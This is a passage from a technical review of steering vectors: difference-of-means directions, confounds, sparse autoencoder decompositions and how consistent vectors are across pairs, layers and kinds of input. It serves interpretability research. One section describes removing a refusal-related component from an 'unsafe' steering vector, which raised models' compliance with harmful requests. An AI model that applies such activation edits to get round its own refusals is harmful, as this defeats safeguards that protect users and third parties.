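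Balancing works on existing texts or pictures, but it requires a label for the confound, which White lacked for brightness, and examples of every combination of concept and confound. Llama 3.2 1B got none of the 4,957 contradictions right and only about 30 of the 11,427 entailments wrong, so there were almost no examples for balancing success against the answer given. Few-shot prompts may supply the missing successes, but then the sets differ in their prompts. When a combination is rare, duplicating its few examples gives their peculiarities more weight. Using the mismatched requests in the refusal studies poses a similar risk, because harmless requests that a model refuses are an unusual group.

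Wang and colleagues let a language model build the contrasts. To get a vector from "treasury" to "bank", GPT-4o writes two lists of clues, as in a word-guessing game. Both lists might contain "money" and "finance", while "teller" appears only in the list for "bank" and "bonds" only in the list for "treasury". Four filters then remove unsuitable pairs:

- The first removes lists that give the word away, contain near-synonyms or very general words, or differ in length by more than two tokens.
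- The second asks GPT-4o to check, among other things, that the shared clues fit both words.
- The third trains a classifier on the steered model's activations and rejects contrasts that it separates with an AUROC below 0.70.
- The fourth merges near-duplicates.

About 130 of every 500 pairs remain. Wang and colleagues then steered Llama 3.1 8B as it completed sentences, and a judge scored from 0 to 2 how far each completion moved towards the target word. When the sentence's opening already suggested the target word, the average score was 1.28, compared with 0.43 for a vector made by subtracting the words' input embeddings. When the opening suggested the source word, such as "treasury", the average fell to 0.66. It was 0.18 on sentences about unrelated concepts, so the vector rarely forced the target word where it didn't belong.

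The filters catch only the faults that someone thought to list. GPT-4o writes the clues, checks them and judges the results, so it may miss the same fault at all three steps, although its judgements agreed well with human annotators' on 200 examples. The third filter can't distinguish a concept from a confound, since a classifier can separate two sets by either. Abstract words such as "ambiguity" and "luck" also pass it less easily, because the model's activations separate their lists less clearly.

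### Correcting the vector afterwards

If the sets can't be fixed, a researcher can try to remove the confound from the vector. When she knows the confound's direction u, of length 1, she replaces d with

d − (u · d)u,

which has no component along u. Yuan and Vlachos suggest doing this with the output vectors of the answer words, so that the corrected vector no longer favours one answer directly. Later layers could still turn what remains into a preference for that answer.

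This kind of projection also removes part of the concept if the concept's direction is not at right angles to u. Suppose the concept is (1, 0), the confound is u = (0.6, 0.8), and the contrast gives d = (1, 0) + 3u = (2.8, 2.4). Then u · d = 3.6, and the corrected vector is (0.64, −0.48). The projection has removed all of the confound but also a fifth of the concept's length, and the corrected vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the concept. Validity and plausibility had a cosine of about 0.6 in some of the tests by Bertolazzi and colleagues. Projecting plausibility out of the validity vector would therefore remove much of what the two share, which may include the network's representation of validity.

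Bertolazzi and colleagues took the mean activation over all validity questions, valid and invalid alike, and subtracted the mean over all plausibility questions. They then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged validity. In Qwen 2.5 32B, this reduced the accuracy gap between arguments whose plausibility matched their validity and arguments whose plausibility did not from 35 to 7 percentage points, with overall accuracy almost unchanged. They interpret this as separating the two concepts. But the two kinds of question also differ in length, in wording and in whether they contain premises, so the correction is itself a difference of means with several confounds.

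The covariance correction of Xenos and colleagues doesn't require a known confound direction. It measures how widely each concept's activations spread in every direction around the average of all the concept means. It then projects the vector onto the few directions where the target concept's spread minus r times the other concepts' average spread is largest. In the experiment with the planted topic, the corrected vector kept 88% of the score it had with balanced data.

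Suppose the target's spread is 1 along the concept's direction and 4 along the topic's, and the other concepts' average spreads are 0.1 and 5. With r = 1, the differences are 0.9 and −1, so the correction keeps the concept and discards the topic. Now suppose the other texts vary little in topic, with a spread of only 0.5. The differences become 0.9 and 3.5, and if the correction keeps one direction, it keeps the topic. The method therefore works for confounds that also vary among the other concepts' texts. If only the texts about bread include recipes, the method may treat "recipe" as part of the concept of bread.

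## What sparse autoencoders find inside a difference vector

To remove a confound from a vector, a researcher needs a label for the confound, its direction, or texts about other concepts. A list of the vector's components would also help her find confounds she hadn't thought of. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce such lists for activations by rewriting each one as a sum of a few directions. Passing a difference of means directly through an SAE gives misleading results, even though it has the same number of entries as an activation.

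### Encoding and decoding an activation

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation a, the encoder computes one number for each of the SAE's features:

z = σ(W·a + c).

Each row of the matrix W gives one feature's score, as a dot product with a. The encoder bias c raises or lowers the scores, and σ sets negative scores to zero. In many SAEs, σ also removes small positive scores, using a cutoff learned for each feature. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

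â = b + Σₖ zₖ·wₖ,

where b is the decoder bias and wₖ is the direction of feature k. This has the same form as the additive model, except that the strengths zₖ cannot be negative. According to *Steering LLMs?* (2026), training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ·(number of non-zero entries in z).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features, with λ setting the balance.

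### Why a difference is an unusual input

*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) appears to be the first paper to explain why direct decomposition fails. Earlier attempts had found features that seemed irrelevant, and the vectors rebuilt from those features often steered worse than the originals. Mayne and colleagues computed a difference of means from 290 contrast pairs about corrigibility and tested it on another 50. They used activations from layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B, where steering worked best. Their SAE had 16,384 features, of which about 173 were active at a typical token.

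They passed the corrigibility vector through the SAE and then, for comparison, a vector of zeros. Four features were among the five most active for both vectors, with similar activations:

| SAE feature | With the zero vector | With the corrigibility vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 89.1 | 95.0 |
| 15603 | 35.9 | 36.3 |
| 7589 | 19.8 | 18.9 |
| 2350 | 10.7 | 11.4 |
| 15471 | 11.8 | not in the top five |
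| 12695 | not in the top five | 22.6 |

The decomposition of a zero vector comes entirely from the encoder bias. The bias is large for feature 4888 because ordinary activations have a strongly negative component along this feature on average, whatever the text, and the SAE learned a positive bias that roughly cancels it. Subtracting one mean from another removes the shared component, but the encoder still adds the bias. The corrigibility vector itself contributed only 95.0 − 89.1, or about 6, to the score.

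The vector is also much shorter than a typical activation, but lengthening it doesn't solve the problem, because multiplying it by ten would turn the contribution of 6 into 60, whereas an ordinary activation contributes a large negative amount. Mayne and colleagues found the same two top features for all seven behaviours they tested, including sycophancy and refusal.

Their conclusion that the decomposition reflects only the bias is slightly too strong. Feature 12695 is not among the zero vector's top five, so the bias alone gives it an activation of at most 10.7. More than half of its activation must therefore come from the corrigibility vector. But a researcher could not have identified this feature without the comparison to the zero vector.

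### When a weight should be negative

A difference vector also needs negative weights, which an SAE does not allow. A feature that is stronger on the negative prompts than on the positive ones has a negative weight in the difference. This is common in a bipolar contrast, where the opposite pole may have features of its own. Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2% of the features active on either side were stronger on the negative prompts. That figure includes features that differ only slightly, so they also looked at the 100 features with the largest average differences. Of these, 58 were stronger on the negative prompts. For the other six behaviours, the number was between 44 and 56.

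Setting negative weights to zero hides these features and can also activate the wrong ones. In the corrigibility data, for example, feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative prompts but not on the positive ones. Feature 3517, which points in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.82), was rarely active on either.

Suppose both directions have length 1, the encoder scores each feature by a dot product with its direction, and there is no bias. Let the difference vector be −2 times the direction of feature 14004. The score for feature 14004 is then −2, which the encoder sets to zero. The score for feature 3517 is −2 × −0.82 = 1.64. The SAE therefore represents the vector as 1.64 units of feature 3517, which has nothing to do with how the prompts differ. The reconstruction still looks passable, because its cosine with the original is 0.82.

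Such a vector may not have a single interpretation. If a text already activates feature 14004 strongly, adding the vector lowers that feature. If the text doesn't activate it, adding the vector may activate feature 3517 instead. Mayne and colleagues suggest that a steering vector's meaning may therefore depend on the activations it is added to, but they did not test this.

### Encoding first and subtracting afterwards

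As a fix, Mayne and colleagues propose passing the positive and negative activations through the SAE separately, then subtracting one set of feature strengths from the other. The SAE receives only ordinary activations, for which its bias is appropriate, and the differences can be negative. If feature 14004 has an average strength of 0.5 on the positive prompts and 2.5 on the negative ones, its weight is −2. Feature 3517 has a strength of zero on both sets of prompts, so its weight is zero.

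They left this method for future work, but others now use versions of it. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) includes one as a baseline. This baseline subtracts the mean feature strengths, keeps a chosen number of the largest and of the most negative differences, and sets the rest to zero. Features that are stronger on the negative side can therefore remain in the vector.

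How much of the original vector does this recover? Nguyen and colleagues, who studied negation in translation, derive the answer. Write each activation as its reconstruction plus an error, a = â + e. Subtracting the mean over the negative set N from the mean over the positive set P gives

d = Σₖ [average of zₖ over P − average of zₖ over N]·wₖ + [average of e over P − average of e over N].

The decoder bias b is the same in every reconstruction, so it cancels, as does any error that is equally large on both sides. The remaining error is the difference between the two sides' average errors, which no choice of features from this SAE can explain.

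That remainder can be large even when the SAE reconstructs activations well. Suppose activations have length 100, the difference of means has length 10, and the SAE has no feature for a component of the difference that has length 6 and occurs only on the positive side. The SAE then loses 0.36% of the squared length of a positive activation, but 36% of the squared length of the difference. The loss may be greater when the SAE was trained on another version of the model. For Llama and Qwen, Nguyen and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base models to the chat models.

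### A single feature for negation

Nguyen and colleagues used this approach to look for individual features that control negation. They ranked the features by how much more strongly each one activated on negated sentences than on affirmative ones, which left out every feature with a negative weight. They then steered with each of the top ten features at a few promising layers. Only a small fraction of these features had a strong effect, but each of the three models had at least one.

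On English sentences, the best feature in Gemma 3 4B added a negation to the translation in 96% of cases and removed one in 91%. The whole difference-of-means vector, at another layer, added one in 98% and removed one in 88%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 84% and 91% for a single feature, and 95% and 91% for the whole vector. The features also worked for other source languages, though the Llama feature was weaker for Vietnamese.

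This is good evidence that one direction is enough to reverse a negation. It doesn't show that the difference of means consists mainly of that direction, because Nguyen and colleagues rescaled each feature's direction to add a vector of the same length as before. Even a feature that made up a small share of the difference would have been added at full strength. The features also respond to different words: Gemma's mainly to the negation marker itself, such as "not", Llama's mainly to other words in a negated sentence, and Qwen's to both.

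A component's size can also be a poor guide to its importance. In Gemma 3 4B and 12B, a single coordinate of the residual stream accounted for 84% to 93% of the squared length of the negation directions. When Nguyen and colleagues set this coordinate to zero and restored the vector's length, the success rates changed by at most 4 percentage points. Removing the coordinate did lower the average cosine between directions from different languages, from about 0.96 to between 0.64 and 0.67. So even if one component makes up nearly all of a vector, as the feature reading predicts, a researcher still has to check that this component produces the effect.

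### Training an SAE on the differences

One can also train a new SAE on differences instead of applying an existing SAE to a difference. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) did this for two contrasts in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*. The first compared answers to biomedical questions from PubMedQA with answers to general instructions from Alpaca. The second compared the most unsafe responses in a safety dataset with safe ones. They sampled 8,192 prompts with responses from each dataset and used two layers each of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

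The texts did not come in pairs, so they made pairs from the activations:

1. They recorded the activation at every token of every response.
2. They divided the activations into batches and matched each positive activation with the negative one in its batch that had the highest cosine with it. One negative activation could serve several positive ones.
3. They subtracted the negative activation from the positive one in each pair.
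4. They trained an SAE with only 16 features on these differences, with an average of four features active per difference and no decoder bias.

Matching similar tokens is meant to cancel what they share and leave the difference in context. The SAE has no decoder bias, so it rebuilds each difference entirely from its 16 directions. The weights again cannot be negative, but this matters less here because the SAE learns its directions from differences. If casual wording is usually weaker on the positive side, one direction can point away from it.

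To interpret the directions, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered with each one and asked GPT-5.4 to describe how the responses had changed. They then used other language model prompts to remove directions that were irrelevant to the positive dataset, didn't reliably produce the described effect or duplicated another direction. Two to four directions remained for each biomedical vector, with descriptions such as cell signalling, disease, treatment and research studies. Four to seven remained for the unsafe vectors, with descriptions that included hacking, explosives and manipulation, but also claims that a request was illegal.

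The main test measured how consistent each direction's effect was. A language model named the most prominent concept that steering had added to each of 128 responses, and Hiramatsu and colleagues computed the average cosine between text embeddings of these names. For the biomedical contrast, the difference of means scored between 0.14 and 0.21, and the separate directions averaged between 0.33 and 0.46. For the unsafe contrast, the separate directions scored higher in three of the four settings. In the fourth, the middle layer of Qwen, the difference of means scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the separate directions, because steering with it mostly produced text about cyberattacks.

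A vector can have a low score without being a mixture. Suppose a network stored "medicine" as a single variable. Steering along it might add a disease to one answer and a drug to another, and the names of these concepts would have a fairly low average cosine similarity. Narrow directions therefore tend to score higher than broad ones, whether or not the broad ones are mixtures.

The selection also favours consistent directions. As a control, Hiramatsu and colleagues put 16 random paired differences through the same filters in each of the eight settings. Only 13 passed, compared with 36 directions from the SAEs, and in one setting none did. In five of the other seven settings, the random differences that passed scored higher than the difference of means, so the filters explain part of the improvement. The SAE directions scored higher than the random ones in six of the seven.

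### Removing one ingredient

The experiment that best supports the mixture reading used the unsafe vector. In three of the four settings, steering with it didn't increase compliance with harmful requests. Hiramatsu and colleagues suspected that the vector also contained a component that makes the model reject such requests, since the SAE had found directions with this effect. They removed the vector's component along one of these directions and steered again. Compliance rose substantially in the middle layer of Qwen, rose more modestly in the middle layer of Llama, and changed little in the later layers.

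Removing part of the unsafe vector revealed a stronger effect, which makes more sense if the vector contained at least two variables whose effects opposed each other. Removing part of a single variable should have weakened its effect. The two sets of inputs probably differed in both harm and refusal, as they did in the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. Text about crimes may lead a model to represent both the content and a reason to refuse it.

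The experiment doesn't show that the SAE had found the network's own variable for rejection. Several directions may overlap enough with such a variable to have the same effect. Also, when there were multiple candidates, Hiramatsu and colleagues chose the one that worked best on a separate set of prompts. A direction from singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions along which the differences are largest, had a weaker effect.

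### Other ways to divide the same vector

SVD did about as well as the SAE on the consistency test, and its directions had a higher average score in five of the eight settings. But its directions represented different things from the SAE's. For the unsafe contrast in the late layer of Qwen, the SAE's directions included manipulative relationships and propaganda, while SVD's included empathy, safety precautions and legal compliance. The two methods therefore divided the same differences into different parts, and their consistency scores were too similar to favor either division.

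The number of parts also depends on the SAE's settings. In one model and layer, Hiramatsu and colleagues increased the number of SAE features from 16 to 32, 64 and 128, and the number of directions that passed the filters rose from 7 to 8, 18 and 33. With 64 features, there were separate directions for malware, software vulnerabilities and denial-of-service attacks. Training with another random seed gave broadly similar concepts, but their number and level of detail changed.

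Hiramatsu and colleagues say that their decomposition is not unique and misses some concepts in the data. They used language models to describe, score and select the directions, without human labels to check the results.

They did check that the SAE could rebuild the original difference of means. They scaled the difference of means to the length of a typical paired difference, and the SAE's reconstruction had an average cosine of 0.96 with it, using 9 to 14 of the 16 features. But the SAE had learned to rebuild differences of this kind, so it should rebuild their average well even if its directions don't match the network's variables.

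### When the pairs determine the parts

If many decompositions fit, one remedy is to find conditions under which only one does. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, give such conditions for the sparse shift autoencoder, which also learns from differences between paired texts. Its encoder has no step that removes negative scores, so a concept can decrease as well as increase. Training looks for the best reconstruction while limiting the average number of concepts that change per pair. The proof that this recovers the true directions requires four conditions:

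- Activations are linear in the concepts, as in the additive model.
- The directions of the concepts that change are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than an activation has entries.
- The changes in the data are varied enough to span all of these concepts.
- For each concept, every other concept changes in some pairs where that one stays fixed, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

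The proof also assumes that the model has one feature per changing concept and that the limit equals the true average number of changes.

The last condition in the list is a problem for ordinary contrast sets, because the intended concept changes in every pair. Let sentiment have direction (1, 0) and topic (0, 1). Suppose some pairs differ only in sentiment, by (1, 0), and others differ in both, for example by (1.5, 2). The second difference is 1.5 units of sentiment plus 2 of topic, but it is also −0.5 units of sentiment plus 2 units of a false topic direction, (1, 1). Both descriptions use two concepts, so limiting the number of concepts doesn't favour the true description.

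Adding pairs that differ only in topic, such as (0, 2), distinguishes the true directions from the false ones, because the true directions describe this difference with one concept and the false ones require two. A researcher who wants to separate the concepts in a contrast therefore needs some pairs in which the concept of interest does not change. The sizes of the changes must also vary. If every pair that differed in both sentiment and topic had exactly the difference (1.5, 2), the model could describe them all with a single direction that mixed the two.

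Joshi and colleagues tested the method on final-layer activations from Gemma 2 2B. They scored how well the learned features correlated with the known concepts, where 1 is a perfect match. On simple word pairs with two correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90 and an existing general-purpose SAE scored 0.58. The advantage was smaller on real datasets, at 0.62 against 0.61 for refusal and 0.76 against 0.74 for truthfulness. A linear classifier trained with labels scored higher than both methods on these two datasets, reaching 0.90 for refusal.

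The theorem doesn't fully cover these experiments. Nobody knows how many concepts change between two real texts, so Joshi and colleagues gave the model as many features as the activation has entries. They also replaced the limit on the number of changes with a limit on their total size, which is easier to optimise. They don't claim that their model is always better than ordinary SAEs.

### How far this supports the mixture reading

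An SAE with 16 features will divide almost any collection of differences into several directions, so finding several is weak evidence that a difference of means is a mixture. The removal experiment is stronger evidence, because removing one part of the unsafe vector had an effect that is hard to explain if the vector is a single variable. However, the experiment doesn't establish which list of parts is correct.

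The mixture reading also predicts that the same parts recur in other contrasts. Hiramatsu and colleagues trained a new SAE for each contrast, so their method does not test this prediction. Encoding first with a general-purpose SAE would test it better, because the SAE's features are fixed before anyone chooses the contrast. A researcher could check whether the features that make up one vector also appear in others, with weights she could predict from how she changed the texts. Another general-purpose SAE might use different features for the same activations, but if the weights changed as predicted under both SAEs, the mixture reading would not require either set of features to be the only correct one.

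The contrast set also affects how many parts the difference vector has. In the negation study, the paired sentences differed only in their negation markers, and one feature was enough to control negation. Biomedical answers differ from general ones in subject, vocabulary and style, so their difference of means would probably be a mixture even if the network stored each of these properties as a single variable.

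## Whether pairs, layers and kinds of input agree on the direction

Subtracting the means gives a single vector whether or not the pairs have anything in common. Sentence pairs that differ only in a negation marker may all shift the activations in much the same way, while pairs of a biomedical and a general answer may each shift them differently. A researcher has to look at the differences for individual pairs to find out how similar they are.

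### Measuring agreement between pairs

Take n contrast pairs, subtract the negative activation from the positive one in each, and rescale every difference to length 1. Call the results u₁, …, uₙ and their mean m. The squared length of m is 1/n² times the sum of all n² dot products uᵢ · uⱼ. Of these, n multiply a vector by itself and equal 1. The other n(n − 1) are cosines between different pairs. If c is the average of those cosines, then

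‖m‖² = (1/n²)·[n + n(n − 1)·c] = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n)·c.

With 100 pairs and c = 0.2, the squared length is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208, so the mean has length 0.46. With c = 0, it has length 0.1. If all the differences pointed the same way, it would have length 1.

The length of m equals the average cosine between the individual differences and their mean, because averaging uᵢ · m/‖m‖ over the pairs gives ‖m‖²/‖m‖. Even unrelated differences have an average cosine of 0.1 with the mean of 100 pairs, because each difference is included in that mean. Comparing each difference with the mean of the other 99 removes this effect, and the average cosine is then about 0 for unrelated differences and about 0.44 when c = 0.2.

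How well the pairs agree depends on how the researcher pairs the texts, though the difference of means does not. In the earlier example, the positive reviews were at (3, 1) and (5, 3) and the negative ones at (1, 2) and (1, 0). One pairing gives the differences (2, −1) and (4, 3), whose cosine is 0.45. The other gives (2, 1) and (4, 1), whose cosine is 0.98. The mean difference is (3, 1) in both cases.

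The average cosine can also be low when the differences follow a very regular pattern. Suppose that a behaviour adds a vector v of length 1 to the positive side of every multiple-choice question, and that answer A differs from answer B by a vector ℓ of length 2, at right angles to v. If A shows the behaviour in half the questions and B in the other half, the differences are v + ℓ and v − ℓ. Two pairs have a cosine of 1 if the same letter shows the behaviour in both, and (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6 otherwise. The average is 0.2 in a large set, as in the example above, but ℓ cancels and the mean is exactly v. So low agreement doesn't prove that the network lacks a single variable for the behaviour. A histogram of the cosines would show the two groups.

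### Sampling noise and a test with flipped signs

A vector from a limited number of pairs also contains some noise. Suppose that each unit-length difference is the sum of a part that all the pairs share and a part that varies independently from pair to pair, averaging to zero. The shared part then has squared length c and the varying part 1 − c. Averaging n pairs leaves the shared part as it is and reduces the squared length of the rest to about (1 − c)/n. The cosine between the measured direction and the shared one is therefore about

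√(c / (c + (1 − c)/n)).

| Average cosine between pairs | 10 pairs | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

In the bottom row, a typical pair has a cosine of only 0.1 with the shared direction, but averaging 1,000 pairs recovers that direction almost exactly. So getting the same vector from new samples is weak evidence that individual pairs agree on the direction.

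To test whether they agree at all, a researcher can flip the signs of the differences at random. If the pairs share no direction, it makes no difference which text in a pair she calls positive, so each difference is as likely to point one way as the other. The test has four steps:

1. Compute the length of the mean difference.
2. Multiply each difference by +1 or −1, chosen at random, and compute the length of the mean again.
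3. Repeat the second step 999 times.
4. Find the share of all 1,000 lengths, including the original, that are at least as long as the original. This share is the p-value.

After flipping, the average squared length is 1/n, because each cosine between two pairs is equally likely to be positive or negative. For 100 pairs that is 0.01, far below the 0.208 in the example. Comparing the differences with random vectors would be a weaker test, because activations vary mostly along a few directions, so even unrelated differences can have large positive and negative cosines. Flipping changes only the signs of these cosines.

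With enough pairs, the test will detect agreement too slight to matter, so the average cosine should be reported with the p-value. The test also requires the pairs to be independent, so if 20 of them are paraphrases of one sentence, it should flip all 20 together.

### Vectors that steer some questions the wrong way

Panickssery and colleagues reported average effects over many test questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each question separately. They used 40 multiple-choice datasets on different behaviours and two older models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they added the difference-of-means vector multiplied by each of seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded the score of the answer showing the behaviour minus the score of the other answer. They fitted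 a line to the seven results. A positive slope means the vector worked as intended.

On several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative slope. An average effect close to zero would be enough to explain this, since small random effects are negative half the time. But on some datasets, such as one about preferring immediate rewards, the slopes formed two clusters, and in some of these, one cluster was negative.

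The form of the answer was part of the explanation. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter (A or B) and which word ("Yes" or "No") marked the answer showing the behaviour, so the vectors should not have favoured any of them. The vectors still worked better when the intended answer had a particular letter or word. For corrigibility this was B, and for a dataset about the model's awareness of being a language model it was A. Balancing the letters keeps them out of the vector, but the effect of adding the vector can still depend on the letter, an interaction that a factorial design can measure. On other datasets, letters and words explained little of the variation.

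Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that steered well with the original prompts mostly did so with the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen, although the effects were smaller on average. The same datasets also tended to steer well in both models, with a correlation of 0.769. Tan and colleagues concluded that success depends mostly on the dataset. That could be because some contrast sets are better than others, or because both models represent the same behaviours in a simple way.

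### Predicting success from the activations

If success depends on the dataset, it may be possible to predict from the activations which datasets will work. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this on 36 of these datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat, in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Braun (2025) extended the work in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. For each dataset, they computed a vector from 250 pairs at layer 13 and tested it on 500 other questions. They recorded the average change in the answer scores and the share of questions on which the vector moved the scores the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

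They used two measures to predict these results. The first was agreement, the average cosine between the pair differences and their mean. The second was separation along the line through the two means:

d′ = |mean projection of the positives − mean projection of the negatives| / √(average of the two variances).

A d′ of 2 means the two sets are two standard deviations apart. Across the 36 datasets in the thesis, those with higher agreement or a higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer reversals, and all four rank correlations were statistically significant. Agreement and d′ also correlated with each other.

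Braun also compared the length of a typical pair difference with the length of the mean difference. The ratio was about 2 for the datasets that steered best and above 4 for those that steered worst. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, the average cosine between two differences would be about 0.25 in the best datasets and less than about 0.06 in the worst. A set of 500 unrelated differences would give a ratio of about 22, so the differences in the worst datasets still partly agreed in direction.

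Some of the correlation with effect size probably comes from the vectors' lengths. Braun added each vector at its original length. The pair differences were about equally long in all the datasets, so where they agreed less, more of them cancelled, leaving a shorter vector that changed the activations less. The correlation with reversals is better evidence that agreement matters, because shortening a vector should weaken its effect without reversing it, at least while the effect is proportional to the vector. Rescaling all the vectors to one length would show how much of the correlation with effect size remains.

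Braun interprets low agreement as a sign that no single direction represents the behaviour well. The example with answer letters suggests that the letters could also contribute. The letter showing the behaviour varies between questions, so the difference between letters lowers agreement in every dataset, especially where the behaviour has only a small effect on the activations. Computing agreement separately for questions where A shows the behaviour and questions where B does would help distinguish the two explanations. Braun also stresses that the results are correlations, and that a clear linear representation could cause both high agreement and successful steering.

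In the thesis, Braun also checked for sampling noise by comparing vectors from random subsets, drawn from 500 pairs, with the vector from all 500. For most datasets, the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150, and it rose fastest for the datasets whose vectors steered best. These figures are inflated because each subset is part of the set it is compared with. Even if the 500 differences were unrelated, the average of 100 of them would have a cosine of about √(100/500), or 0.45, with the full average. An average cosine of just 0.03 between the differences would raise this to 0.9.

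### Seven prompts for one behaviour

Both works also computed seven vectors for every dataset, each from a different kind of prompt. The prompts combined up to three elements: the answer letter already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. When the prompt had no answer letter filled in, the activation came from the last token before the answer.

The seven vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain this, since two vectors from the same kind of prompt had a cosine above 0.99 with 200 or more pairs. With only 5 to 30 pairs, the noise would have hidden any difference between the prompts. The position of the activation probably explains some of the disagreement. At the answer letter, the model is computing what comes after the answer, while one token earlier it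 is still computing the answer.

The vectors were about equally effective despite their different directions. All seven kinds moved the scores as intended on average, but each moved the scores on 29% to 43% of the questions the wrong way. Datasets that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt were usually hard to steer with the others too. Braun and colleagues see this as further evidence that the dataset matters most.

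The results for individual questions were much less consistent. Different vectors often worked well on different questions, and for the vectors from worked examples alone, several of the correlations in per-question success were negative. If all seven vectors acted through a single variable for the behaviour, we would expect them to succeed on the same questions. They may instead act through different mechanisms, each of which works on only some questions.

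Pairs agreed much more when the prompts included instructions. With an instruction and no filled-in letter, vectors from 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector for most datasets. By the formula above, this requires an average cosine between pairs of nearly 0.5, about twice that of the best datasets with filled-in letters alone. Yet these vectors steered no better. Braun tested all the vectors on prompts without instructions, which may have put the ones made with instructions at a disadvantage.

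Another, simpler explanation is that every positive prompt contains an instruction to show the behaviour and every negative one an instruction to avoid it, so every pair includes the difference between the two instructions. This shared difference makes the pairs more alike, whether or not it has much to do with how the model behaves without instructions. Leaving out the answer letter also raises agreement, because the difference between A and B no longer changes sign from question to question. Neither change necessarily brings the pairs' mean closer to the behaviour.

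### From layer to layer

All these vectors came from one layer, and the direction for a concept can be quite different at other layers. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, computed the difference of means between social media posts about self-harm and other posts at every layer of four small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They used two collections, of 400 and 600 posts, and took the activation at the last token.

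Directions from neighbouring layers had an average cosine between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the model and the collection. Directions from the first third of the layers had an average cosine of 0.14 to 0.38 with those from the last third. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros conclude that the direction rotates as the text passes through the network, and that a direction from an early layer will not work in a late one.

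The high cosines between neighbouring layers are partly due to the residual stream, because most of what is there before a layer is still there after it. The low cosines between distant layers may have the same cause. Suppose that every layer adds something to the difference at right angles to what is already there, and that neighbouring layers have a cosine of 0.9. The cosine between layers 18 apart is then 0.9¹⁸, or about 0.15. The early component keeps its original direction and length, but the later additions together are much longer.

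A researcher can distinguish the two cases by taking the dot product of the early and late differences before rescaling them. If the early component is intact, the dot product equals the squared length of the early difference. If the direction has really rotated, the dot product is smaller. If we interpret the direction as a feature, an intact early component could mean that the network writes the concept once and then adds its consequences.

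The difference of means can separate the two sets best at an earlier layer than the one where the concept is easiest to classify. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, on the larger collection, the sets were furthest apart along the difference of means at layer 14 of 28, while a linear classifier did best at layer 27. Gemma 3 4B had the most accurate classifier of the four models on the smaller collection but the lowest separation along the difference of means, at 0.71 standard deviations. Its classifier probably combined many small differences that the difference of means mostly misses.

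### Two and three in different kinds of picture

Pairs can agree on a direction because they are all of the same kind. A direction for "three rather than two" from handwritten digits, for example, may be unrelated to the one from pictures of raised fingers. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, compared such directions in 46 image networks. They used handwritten digits, fingers, dots and computer-generated spheres for the step from two to three. They also studied nine other changes, such as clean to dirty in pictures of carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms.

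No two photographs differ only in number, so they had to construct the pairs. Within each kind of picture, they matched every image of two with an image of three in the way that made the total distance between the activations as small as possible. They then measured the cosine between each difference and the mean of the others of its kind, and between each difference and the mean from another kind. To count as agreement, the average had to be significantly higher than for random pairs of images:

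| Change | Agreement within one kind | Agreement across kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| All ten changes | 99.1% | 52.2% |

The percentages are shares of all the tests on the 46 networks. The rows are not fully comparable, because the concepts differ in the number of images and how strict the test was. The ages had 74 images per group and only two kinds of picture, faces and hands. "Dry" and "wet" had 30 images per group and at least four kinds of picture, which made agreement harder to detect. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that the gap also arises because wrinkles look much the same on faces and hands, while three dots look nothing like the digit 3.

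Agreement also varied a great deal between networks. In one trained only to classify labelled images, the cosines for two and three were 0.45 to 0.59 within each kind of picture. Across kinds, 8 of the 12 comparisons were no better than chance, and the other 4 had cosines of at most 0.05. In a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions, all 12 were better than chance, with cosines from 0.08 to 0.29. Captions may help because the word "three" describes both three fingers and three spheres.

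Those cosines understate how similar the averaged directions are, because they compare a direction with single differences, which are noisy. Dividing each one by the cosine between the tested pictures' differences and their own mean roughly corrects for this. In the CLIP model, the direction from spheres had a cosine of 0.21 with the differences between pictures of dots, and the dots' own mean had a cosine of 0.51 with them, which gives 0.21/0.51, or 0.41. Testing the direction from dots on spheres gives 0.29/0.72, or 0.40. So the cosine between the two number directions is about 0.4. For dots and fingers it is only about 0.15. In SigLIP, another model trained on captions, it is about 0.7 for dots and spheres.

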